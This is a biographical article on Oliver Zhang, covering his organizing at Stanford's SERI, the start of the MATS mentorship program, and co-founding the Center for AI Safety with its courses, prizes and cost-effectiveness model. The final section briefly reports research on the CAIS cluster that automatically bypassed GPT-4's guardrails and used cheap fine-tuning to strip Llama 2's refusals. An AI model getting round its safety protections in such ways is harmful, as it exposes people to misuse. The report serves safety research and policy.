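# Oliver Zhang: from Stanford student organizer to co-founder of the Center for AI Safety

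## Stanford and the start of the MATS training program, 2021 to 2022

Oliver Zhang co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy on the dangers of artificial intelligence. *Center for AI Safety*, a page in The Org's online directory of company staff, lists him as a co-founder. Before CAIS he organized programs at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and in 2021 he helped start ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors.

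AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including human extinction. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their aims as rules, so a system can behave well in training and still have learned something they did not intend. Most of Zhang's work in these years was field-building, which enlarges or improves a research field through training, funding, events and outreach. The results appear in other people's papers and careers, so it is often hard to tell how much any one organizer contributed.

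Stanford's program on existential risks grew out of a freshman class. Such risks threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby began developing the class in 2018, according to a July 2023 Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku, republished by the Anchorage Daily News. Edwards, a Stanford fellow, had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Luby is a professor of medicine who works on infectious disease. They taught pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards had expected students to worry about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about the possibility that AI could become as smart as humans and destroy them.

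SERI began in 2020 at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, with Luby and Edwards as co-directors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, recommended it for funding in about 2021. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes faculty and students, from freshmen to postdocs, working together on conferences, classes, reading groups (including an introduction to AI safety) and a ten-week summer research program with mentors. Past student projects included a study of the "nuclear hotline" and forecasts of how fast AI might take off. Founders Pledge also warned that SERI's effects would be slow and hard to measure, since undergraduates who take up the subject may not be able to do much about it for years.

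Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start. In December 2019, it recommended $250,000 for Luby and Edwards's student education work, according to its *Stanford University* grant page. A further $1.5 million over two years followed in January 2021, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, published by the foundation Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, had added $125,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

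No reliable public source gives Zhang's subject at Stanford, the years he attended or whether he graduated. This account of his work for SERI before MATS relies on a short note by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which makes grants for AI safety projects. The fund wrote that Zhang and a fellow organizer, Victor Warlop, had worked on several field-building programs for SERI, "such as hackathons and summer research programs", and had already run one round of MATS. It gave no dates and did not explain what either of them did. SERI's website still lists the undergraduate research fellowships it held in the summers of 2020 and 2021, which may be the summer programs the fund meant.

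### The trial of late 2021

The earliest document about MATS is a post on Zhang's profile at LessWrong, a discussion site where much early alignment research first appeared. The post, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, dates from early December 2021, six weeks into a trial of the program. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, did all the mentoring. Zhang and his fellow organizers found the participants, arranged their pay and gave them a community to work in.

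They asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course run from Cambridge, to name promising participants, and interviewed those people instead of holding an open call. Those who were selected spent ten paid hours a week for six weeks on Hubinger's reading list. As a last task, each participant wrote what the organizers called a distillation and expansion of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's companion site for alignment research). This meant explaining the original more clearly and then developing the idea further. Hubinger picked the pool of posts, and participants signed up for the ones that interested them.

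The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these pieces between December 7 and December 17. Hubinger would judge each one to decide who went on to original research. The organizers also invited readers to vote and comment, and researchers Hubinger knew could offer to mentor a participant whose piece they liked. In the next stage, each scholar would spend two months working, alone or in a team, on a problem from Hubinger's list. If Hubinger thought the research was good, the organizers hoped to extend it.

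This filter let a busy mentor see how well someone understood a difficult idea, and whether they had anything to add to it, before committing two months to them. But Hubinger alone chose the reading, the source posts, the research problems and the people, so the trial could only find scholars who suited his view of the field.

The program was also narrower than its later reputation suggests. When a reader asked what "alignment theory" meant, an organizer replied that they had no concrete definition, but that the term covered work that would "reason about alignment from first principles" instead of running experiments. One example was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper with Hubinger as first author about how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. In the longer run, the organizers wanted to create a self-sustaining community of mentors and mentees and help people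 move from finishing a reading group to doing alignment research as a part-time or full-time job.

Edwards later criticized the forum-based research on which the trial depended. In a 2023 interview with the Washington Post about AI safety writing in general, he called the forum posts "really readable" and noted that comments worked as a kind of peer review, with authors revising their text in response. But he thought the forums let ideas go without the precision that expert vetting brings, and he described the result as an "alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. The MATS trial fits that description fairly well, since its participants started from forum posts and produced more of them. That seems a small drawback for a first exercise in understanding other people's ideas. It would have mattered more if forum posts had remained the program's main product, but MATS scholars later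 published at major conferences.

### The second round

In April 2022, Zhang and Warlop announced a larger version of the program with a third organizer and co-author, Ryan Kidd, who held a physics doctorate from the University of Queensland and had done independent alignment research for SERI. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Zhang, 2022) listed six mentors, up from one in the trial: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Anyone could now apply. The ideal applicant knew the field about as well as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals, had some technical research experience in a field such as machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, and strongly wanted a career in alignment.

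Each mentor wrote a set of selection questions, and applicants had to answer the questions of every mentor they hoped to work with. The program then ran in stages:

- From June 6 to July 1, participants read and discussed one research agenda for about ten hours a week.
- From July 4 to July 15, each worked with a mentor on a two-week "research sprint" to test whether they suited each other.
- From July 25 to September 16, those who passed did eight weeks of intensive research in Berkeley.

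Participants received $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 at the end of the third. The program also covered housing, office space and other expenses. It seems to have kept the distilling exercise from the trial. A post titled *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)* links to the announcement and is dated three days after the sprint was due to end.

Kidd, Warlop and Zhang also explained this design in the announcement, one of the fuller statements of field-building strategy to carry Zhang's name. They called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet settled on shared basic concepts and methods. Nobody could know which line of work would succeed, so they wanted to back many to "decorrelate failure". If new researchers are spread across six agendas, a mistake in one need not undermine work on the others.

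But they preferred scholars to spend the first few months on an established mentor's problems rather than invent their own agendas, partly because one-to-one work with a mentor seemed to them the quickest way to learn and partly because a scholar could be useful as a research assistant. In the short run, the variety therefore had to come from the mentors, and increasing their number from one to six put the argument into practice.

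The organizers considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". For the same reason, they let mentors shape the program to their own preferences and leave it whenever they liked. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of the field because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, lacked financial stability or could not take risks.

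One reader of the announcement noticed that those two commitments conflicted. A student who gave up other summer plans for MATS might be dropped after the sprint in mid-July, with half the summer gone. That prospect would deter risk-averse people from applying, although risk aversion was one of the barriers the organizers had promised to lower. The reader suggested either two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, like the laboratory rotations in some doctoral programs, or a guaranteed fallback project such as paid distillation work. The strength of the objection depended on how many participants the mentors turned away after the sprint, a figure the announcement did not include. The $6,000 helped but did not replace a lost summer job or internship.

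### Who paid for the first two rounds

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for the first round and three more totaling $1,008,127 for the second. It revised the second figure in January 2023, so the organizers may have been working with a different sum in the spring of 2022. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and logistics for university groups, and not directly to Zhang or Warlop.

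A second funder dealt with the organizers by name. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, lists three MATS grants from 2022 in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*. (The Zhang among those authors is Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the fund and a different person.)

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
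|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $195,000 | First round |
| February 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Oliver Zhang | $3,600 | Running a mentorship program with Hubinger |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second round |
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Victor Warlop | $316,000 | Pairing applicants with mentors |
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Victor Warlop | $27,000 | Managing the first two rounds, paid retroactively |

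ARM Fund's *Grants* lists $300,000 to "Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang" for the second round of MATS. This is almost certainly the $316,000 grant with the amount rounded, because the ARM Fund launched only in December 2023 and its list of past grants consists of ones that its team had recommended under the Long-Term Future Fund.

In explaining the grant, Bergal and colleagues write that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research when MATS began. Many of the openings were informal, and people found them through cold emails or a meeting at a conference. MATS generally had many more qualified applicants than places. One drawback the fund's managers saw was that MATS scholars had fewer natural routes into a job with a manager afterwards than interns inside an organization did. Many went on to independent projects supported by grants, some from the same fund.

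### When Zhang left, and who founded MATS

No source gives the date on which Zhang stopped running MATS, but the documents narrow it down to a few months. He co-signed the April 2022 announcement. In May, when the organizers extended the application deadline by a week, Kidd told applicants to write to "me or Victor" with questions. In June the Long-Term Future Fund paid Warlop alone for managing the first two rounds. When MATS opened applications in October for its winter round, with seventeen mentors, the announcement no longer listed Zhang as an author.

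Zhang most likely handed over the daily work in the spring or summer of 2022, while he was also setting up CAIS with the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Each clue is weak on its own. He could have been organizing the program without answering applicants' mail, and he could have helped manage the second round even though Warlop was paid for it, since the ARM Fund credits them both. The absence of his name in October is stronger evidence, because he had signed both earlier announcements.

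It is harder to say who founded MATS, because the program's own account gives different names. Its current staff page lists Kidd as chief executive, president and co-founder, and Christian Smith as chief operating officer and co-founder. Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, but he is not one of the three people who wrote the April 2022 announcement. Zhang and Warlop are not listed, but this is only weak evidence that they weren't founders, since the page covers current staff and both had moved on.

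The page is good evidence of how MATS describes its leaders today but weaker evidence about autumn 2021, because "co-founder" may refer to the independent organization that grew out of the SERI program. Sources written closer to that autumn are stronger. The post that introduced the trial is on Zhang's profile, the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant in February 2022 for running the mentorship program with Hubinger, and the ARM Fund credits him and Warlop with running the first round. Together, these sources establish that Zhang was one of the people who started MATS, but not whose idea it was or how the organizers divided the work.

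In the December 2021 post, the organizers offered to write up how MATS came about for other community builders, and a reader replied that they would like to see it. The organizers do not seem to have published such an account. Until somebody does, it is safe to call Zhang one of the organizers who began MATS at SERI in 2021, and to reserve "co-founder" for the people MATS calls co-founders, noting that the title may describe a later stage.

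### MATS after the first two rounds

The summer 2022 round was the last that Zhang helped announce. Johannes Treutlein, a scholar in that round, co-wrote the paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* with his mentor, Hubinger, and has worked on alignment at the AI company Anthropic since 2024. Thomas Larsen, another scholar, worked with Wentworth and later founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. MATS lists both among its alumni. Treutlein wrote that the program had acted as a matchmaker between him and Hubinger, which is close to what the organizers had said they wanted.

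Other people developed the program from there. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 for the third round, this time through a different nonprofit, AI Safety Support. MATS has since become an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. Its fellows now spend twelve weeks on research, receive a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week of computing resources, and can apply for a further six to twelve months of funding. Theory of the kind the 2021 organizers had in mind is now one track among several, alongside experiments on models, AI governance, biological risk, computer security and the founding of new safety organizations.

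In 2026, MATS counted 631 researchers who had taken part since late 2021. They had produced more than 220 papers, with over 19,000 citations in total, and 75% of alumni were working in AI alignment, transparency or security. That percentage cannot be attributed to the training alone, because the program had selected people who already wanted such a career from the start.

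## Co-founding the Center for AI Safety and running its first programs

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) seems to have begun using its name in public in the summer of 2022. When Zhang, Dan Hendrycks and four others announced a summer course on May 4, they mentioned no organization behind it. By August 4, CAIS was offering prizes in its own name. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, later wrote that a Long-Term Future Fund grant had supported him for the first half of the work and that he had been a CAIS employee for the second. These dates don't establish when CAIS was legally founded, since founders often incorporate an organization some months before they announce it.

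Hendrycks produced a lecture course on AI safety at UC Berkeley and created one of the most widely used tests of language models. He directs CAIS and has advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety.

Sources disagree over whether Hendrycks founded CAIS alone. The Org, a directory site, lists Zhang as co-founder but gives no date or supporting document. CAIS's *Chief Operating Officer* notice, which a recruiting site reposted without a date, calls Hendrycks "our founder and Director" and does not mention Zhang. The notice refers to CAIS's campaign for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024, so CAIS wrote it well over a year after the events in question. The notice was meant to tell applicants whom they would be working for, so CAIS had little reason to mention who else was there at the start. Still, the description is CAIS's own, and a directory page is not strong evidence against it.

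Zhang's activity in 2022 somewhat supports calling him a co-founder. He signed the course announcement in May and the prize announcement in August, and he took applicants' questions when CAIS advertised for staff. This is not proof, because Woodside was just as visible in those months and called Hendrycks the chief executive without giving Zhang any title. Most likely, Hendrycks led and Zhang helped him start CAIS. "Co-founder" is a fair description of that role, as long as it doesn't imply that the two had equal parts.

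### What CAIS wanted to change

Zhang advertised jobs at the Center for AI Safety on the EA Forum, where he posts as Oliver Z. The center wanted a project manager, an operations manager, a research engineer and a chief of staff, all full-time in San Francisco and as soon as possible. He put the advertisement in a hiring thread meant for May to September 2022. When another user told him that few people were still reading it, he admitted that he had missed the end date.

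The notice also contains an early statement of CAIS's purpose. CAIS hoped that most machine learning researchers would one day know the arguments about AI risk and that "a significant proportion of them" would work directly on safety problems. Toward this goal, it planned to do its own experimental research and run competitions, workshops, fellowships and summer programs.

CAIS's field-building differed from that of MATS, which took people who already wanted a career in alignment and could grow only as fast as its supply of mentors. CAIS was trying to win over a profession that already had the technical skills, and a prize or workshop can reach hundreds of researchers without taking any mentoring time. The plan's weakness was that it needed many of these researchers to change what they worked on, and a researcher can understand an argument without accepting it, or accept it and carry on with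 the same work.

### ML Safety Scholars

In May, Zhang helped announce ML Safety Scholars, a paid nine-week online program for undergraduates. Woodside (TW123), Hendrycks (Dan H), Mantas Mazeika, Zhang, Sidney Hough and Kevin Liu signed the announcement, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022), with their forum names. Woodside told a reader that they had seen the need for such a course only a few weeks earlier.

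Students were to spend two weeks on general machine learning, with lectures from MIT, and three on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), with material from the University of Michigan, New York University and the AI company Hugging Face. They would then spend three weeks on safety, using Hendrycks's lectures, before doing a final project. Applicants needed calculus, some programming and either linear algebra or statistics, but no background in machine learning. All the lectures were free online or soon would be. The organizers added teaching assistants, deadlines, fellow students and a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 for students who skipped the project.

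More than 450 people applied, and the program admitted just over 100. Sixty-three graduated (about 60%) and 41 dropped out. In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 graduates told Woodside that the course had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one saw it as less important. Almost half had worked more than 30 hours a week, and most would not have taken part without the stipend. Every graduate filled in the survey because the last payment depended on it. Woodside acknowledged that leaving out the students who had dropped out made the results look better. He planned a follow-up in the spring to find out what the graduates had gone on to do.

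The students were also not quite the people CAIS most wanted to reach. Ninety percent of the graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or the effective altruism movement, and two-thirds had read a book on AI safety. This was to be expected, since the organizers had advertised on the EA Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups. The course's intake resembled that of MATS more than that of a campaign to reach the whole profession, although its students were younger and knew less.

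Woodside was frank about what had gone wrong. The deep learning material moved too fast, so students fell behind and spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. He thought the readings should have included more of the case against AI risk. The weekly discussions went badly because there were too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students sat in online breakout rooms with people who had switched off their cameras. Applicants had ticked a box to confirm they had 30 to 40 hours a week to spare, but many assumed the figure was exaggerated.

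He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him because he had assumed that people involved in effective altruism would not cheat. At least two seemed to have enrolled for the stipend and not to be interested in the content. He partly blamed his own rules. He had started without a detailed plagiarism policy and had been slow to grant extensions, so students who fell behind could feel that they had no honest option. Women were much more likely than men to drop out (an odds ratio of 5.5, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12), and he regretted not following up sooner with those who were struggling.

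Zhang deserves very little of the credit or blame for this. Woodside spent at least 30 hours a week on the program while it ran and designed the materials and policies with Hendrycks. He thanked Zhang for "occasionally providing operational support".

### Prizes for explaining the problem

CAIS also tried to improve the arguments for AI safety. On August 4, 2022, Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (2022) offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 in *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials* for explanations of AI safety that an outsider could follow. They thought that few technologists, researchers or policymakers took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, partly because good short introductions were scarce. A newcomer might have to read a book or a very long series of forum posts to learn why people were worried.

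The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) required entries to make sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on the subject, or visited LessWrong or the EA Forum. Entries had to draw on several sources and explain existing ideas, because the bounty was not for original research. Videos, podcasts and artwork were eligible along with essays, and CAIS expected most winners to take less than half an hour to get through. People could also win a nominal prize for pointing out good older material. The competition ran until December 31, and CAIS could award the money at any point before then.

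One reader thought the prizes were too small, because an excellent piece might take more than 100 hours and even a winner would then earn less than $20 an hour. The reader also suspected that most of the benefit would come from a few excellent pieces. Another asked where CAIS meant to publish the results, since writing an explainer for a news site is very different from writing a report for a think tank. CAIS replied that it might publish or adapt some entries but did not promise to. When someone later asked whether the competition was still open, Zhang said that it was, that CAIS had been awarding prizes throughout, and that it would post the results in January. He did not name the winners or say how many there were.

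The August post also gave the results of an earlier contest with the same budget. *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition*, from spring 2022, asked for paragraphs and one-liners of up to 25 words that would persuade policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers that AI risk was real. Twenty-nine volunteers helped sort the more than 800 submissions, the organizers checked the facts, and CAIS released roughly the best tenth.

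A reader of the announcement called the project "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for persuasive arguments whether or not they were true, and only for one side of the question. The rules partly addressed this by barring misleading entries and having judges weigh soundness as well as effect. But no rule could fix the one-sidedness, because the organizers had set out to collect arguments for a conclusion they already held. That complaint applies less to the August bounty, since explainers, unlike slogans, have room for doubts and objections.

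Zhang probably helped run the spring contest too. In August, he, Woodside and Hendrycks called it "our previously-announced" competition and released its results as their own team's work. This is good evidence that he was involved by the end, but it doesn't prove that he co-wrote the original announcement.

### The competition that lost its money

The largest of these early competitions, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, was never completed. In October 2022, the Center for AI Safety offered awards of $50,000 to $100,000, up to $500,000 in total, for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, and a popular one can shape a whole field's research because people work on what they can measure. Entrants needed only a short written proposal. Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns were to judge the entries, which were due by August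 2023.

The money came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. A reader later found the website down and asked whether the competition was still open. Someone replied that CAIS had cancelled it and referred the question to Zhang, who confirmed that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded."

The Future Fund had also supported ML Safety Scholars and the spring arguments contest, so CAIS's early programs depended heavily on a single donor. Both had ended by the time FTX failed. The Center for AI Safety revived the benchmark idea in March 2024, when its *$250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* (2024) offered half the earlier maximum, with money from the foundation Schmidt Sciences.

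### Putting a number on field-building

With money tighter, it mattered more which programs did the most good per dollar. CAIS commissioned a mathematical model to estimate this, and in July 2023 *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applied it to four kinds of student program. The paper's acknowledgements thank Hendrycks and Zhang for "high-level guidance", so the model was not Zhang's own work, but he defended two of the model's assumptions in the comments.

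*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs). The expected QARYs from one participant are:

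scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over a 60-year career of (hours worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of a person's research relative to an hour of a scientist's. It is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. The time discount makes research done a year from now worth 20% less than research done today. The modelers estimate the total with and without the program, then divide the difference by the cost in millions of dollars.

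Their simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. The program leads those who become scientists to work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant to safety. Without discounting, that is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, 11.6 for the group, and 58 per million dollars.

The modelers added two baselines in which a funder simply pays a researcher to study trojans, which are hidden behaviors in an AI system that a particular input triggers.

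| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

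One reader did not understand how, in the baselines, paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. A second reader worked out most of the answer, and Zhang confirmed that a factor of about 100 "comes from getting 10x in relevance and 10x in ability". CAIS rated trojans research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and the model assumes that the funder can pick a scientist ten times as able as the average. Discounting and a small allowance for productivity reduce the factor from 100 to 84.

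The tenfold ability applies only to the baselines. Students in the four programs have an ability close to 1, except the PhD students in the university group, at about 1.5. The assumption Zhang was defending therefore makes CAIS's own programs look worse by raising the standard they have to meet. It also affects which option comes out ahead in some comparisons. If the funder can find only a scientist of average ability, the baseline falls from 170 to about 17 QARYs per million dollars, and ML Safety Scholars, at 19, moves from far behind to slightly ahead. The student group overtakes the scientist once the scientist's ability drops to a little over eight times the average. The undergraduate stipends stay ahead unless the scientist is about twenty times as able as the average.

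The tenfold figure for relevance is harder to test this way, because CAIS's opinions about which research matters affect every row of the table. The modelers calculated that two plausible views on relevance could produce estimates of a program's final impact that differ by a factor of a thousand. They disclosed this, and described most of their inputs as first guesses made after "a short moment of thought".

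Zhang's other reply explained why a PhD student counts for less than a scientist. He wrote that in the model, the average scientist is worth about ten times "the average PhD at graduation", because few PhDs become scientists and the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. The first reason is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a scientist has usually had longer to collect citations. His wording is also slightly off. In the model, a student's hour counts as 0.1 of a scientist's during the PhD, but the expected figure rises to about 0.67 after graduation, because a few graduates become professors and a professor's hour counts as ten.

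This second ratio has less effect on the ranking of the baselines. A PhD student's hour would have to be worth about half of a scientist's, five times the figure in the model, for the two baselines to come out equal. When the modelers widened or narrowed the gap between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about three, only the student group's result changed by a similar factor, probably because it is the only program with many current PhD students.

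The discount rate has a much larger effect on the totals. Together with the allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI, it cuts the estimate for ML Safety Scholars from 1,000 QARYs per million dollars to 19, because undergraduates do most of their research many years later. The modelers justified the 20% rate by arguing that new research fields grow exponentially, so early work shapes them most. Someone who expects the most useful safety research to depend on future AI systems would choose a lower rate and get far higher totals for every student program.

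After Zhang's reply, another reader reported searching the published code for the tenfold ability and finding every ability setting equal to one. Nobody seems to have answered. The factor must have entered the calculation somewhere, because one year of work at ten times the relevance comes to about nine QARYs after discounting, and reaching 84 requires another factor of about ten. The modelers had published their code and invited others to adapt it, but an outsider still could not easily check the number Zhang had just confirmed.

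The model's low score for ML Safety Scholars fits what Woodside had learned about his students. The modelers attributed the score mainly to the course's small effect on the relevance of its students' future research, and a course can change little for people already interested in safety. CAIS had already stopped running the course when the model appeared. Ten weeks earlier, in May 2023, Woodside told a prospective applicant under the announcement by TW123 and colleagues that the program would not return that year. He recommended another online course, Intro to ML Safety, which covered only the safety material, took much less time, paid a much smaller stipend and required students to know machine learning already.

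## Managing the Center for AI Safety and his present role

Public sources give Zhang's title at CAIS as co-founder in its first year and managing director by March 2026. Cause IQ, a directory of American nonprofits, lists him as co-founder beside figures from CAIS's 2022 tax return, which the tax authority received in November 2023. The title probably comes from that return too, because Cause IQ lists pay for only some people, including Zhang, and directories of this kind usually take pay from tax returns.

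If so, CAIS called Zhang a co-founder in a government filing, which is better evidence than The Org's directory page. The case against calling him a co-founder is then weaker, since it rested on a job notice that named Hendrycks as CAIS's founder. Cause IQ also dates CAIS's formation to April 2022, shortly before Zhang and his colleagues announced their summer course.

The evidence for the second title is a secondhand report that CAIS's "About us" page listed Zhang as managing director on March 16, 2026. No source gives the date he took the post. His name also appears on Wellfound, a startup jobs site, beside an undated CAIS advertisement for an operations associate. The advertisement is probably from 2023 or later, because Wellfound lists CAIS as having 11 to 50 people and CAIS had five employees in 2022. This suggests that he kept recruiting for CAIS after its first year, but Wellfound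 doesn't give his title.

Cause IQ's list of CAIS personnel, last updated in January 2024, includes Bri Treece as chief operating officer, so Zhang may not have run all of CAIS's operations in those years.

### What the managing director does

The Center for AI Safety's advertisement for a more junior position, *Special Projects Manager*, gives the fullest public description of the role. The advertisement is undated but seems to be from 2025, and it doesn't mention a president, a position CAIS created in June 2026. CAIS wrote that AI safety videos, articles and social media posts were reaching millions of people, and that it wanted to start several projects quickly while interest was growing.

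The new manager would work with the executive director, Hendrycks, and the managing director to find, evaluate and launch these projects. Ideas would come mainly from conversations with Hendrycks. The manager would interview people, read the literature, look at what competitors were doing and define success. The managing director would then help turn the idea into a plan with deliverables, a timeline and a budget. Once work began, the manager would run the project day to day and take serious problems to the managing director, along with a proposed solution.

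According to this description, the managing director helps decide which projects go ahead and must then ensure that they are affordable and get finished. The notice covers only the part of the job that one subordinate would see, and it doesn't name the managing director. If Zhang already held the post in 2025, these were among his duties.

### Kidd's "amplifiers"

Ryan Kidd, who organized the second round of MATS with Zhang and later became the program's co-director, has also described him as someone who makes projects grow. Kidd, in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a set of slides for the group ALIGN Japan, sorted the people AI safety needs into three types:

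- Connectors build new paradigms, or basic approaches to the problem. Kidd's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.
- Iterators push existing approaches further. Here he named Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks.
- Amplifiers scale projects. He named Bill Zito, Oliver Zhang, Emma Abele and Chris Akin.

The slides are undated, but they cover the sixth round of MATS, which ran in the summer of 2024. Kidd also ranked the types of people that different organizations need:

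| Kind of organization | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies that are scaling up | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Growing technical safety organizations (10 to 30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Small technical safety organizations (under 10) | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Kidd's ranking puts amplifiers first in only one row, but CAIS fits that row well. Built In San Francisco, a job site, lists CAIS as having 25 employees. The openings beside that figure include a chief of staff to the president, so the count is probably from June 2026 or later. By Kidd's ranking, the most valuable hire would have been another iterator when CAIS had five employees, and someone who could organize other people's work as it grew past ten. Kidd did not explain the ranking on the slides, but a likely reason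 is that a growing group already has a research direction and is short of people to hire staff, plan projects and keep them moving.

Kidd's opinion carries some weight because he had worked with Zhang. But he gave only Zhang's name and category, so the slides don't show which projects he had in mind or how well Zhang had scaled them. The same slide lists Hendrycks as an iterator, which fits the most likely division of work at CAIS, with Hendrycks leading the research and Zhang organizing.

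### Three research papers

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research*, a list of its papers up to September 2026, includes three with an Oliver Zhang as a co-author. The list doesn't give affiliations, but this is almost certainly the same person, because all three are CAIS projects with Hendrycks as last author.

| Paper | Date | Zhang's place among the listed authors |
|---|---|---|
| *The WMDP Benchmark* | March 2024 | 18th of 54 |
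| *Humanity's Last Exam* | January 2025 | 15th of 19 |
| *Utility Engineering* | February 2025 | 10th of 11 |

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A model's score roughly measures how much knowledge it contains that could help someone cause mass harm. Researchers can also use the questions to test "unlearning", which means removing that knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. The WMDP paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT that lowered models' scores on the questions and largely preserved their general language ability.

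*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard academic questions for testing AI models, built because models were getting near-perfect scores on older tests. *Utility Engineering* studies whether AI systems develop consistent preferences of their own as they become more capable, and how developers might change those preferences.

CAIS lists the papers without describing what Zhang contributed to any of them. On the first two, it puts asterisks beside some names, but not his; these usually mark people who shared the leading or senior role. His position in the middle of two long author lists suggests a supporting role, which could have been anything from writing questions to managing the project. On *Utility Engineering*, he is listed just before Hendrycks, and a place near the end sometimes goes to a senior contributor, but nothing else suggests that he was one.

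None of the 13 papers that CAIS lists after *Utility Engineering* names him. This is weak evidence about whether he was still at CAIS, because most of its earlier papers don't name him either.

### What CAIS did in these years

Zhang helped run CAIS, but he has no other public connection to most of its work after 2022. CAIS became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of the major AI companies. In 2024, CAIS and its sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, campaigned for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

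Good Ventures, which had also paid for student work at SERI, provided most of the money for this growth. Cause IQ lists two Good Ventures grants to CAIS for general support, of $5.16 million and about $4 million, and $909,000 from Founders Pledge.

CAIS also lent computing power to outside researchers, since many academics could not afford to experiment on large models. An earlier version of its *Compute Cluster* page describes free access to 256 A100s, which are Nvidia data-center chips, and a team to help users. The cluster supported professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich, among others.

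One group that used the cluster found a way to automatically bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Both results mattered for policy because they showed how easily people could remove the protections companies built into their models.

The cluster later shrank to 80 A100s, according to a newer version of the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page. At the time of the earlier version, CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. Running the cluster was the kind of field-building Zhang had worked on since Stanford, but CAIS does not say on either page who managed it or why it shrank.

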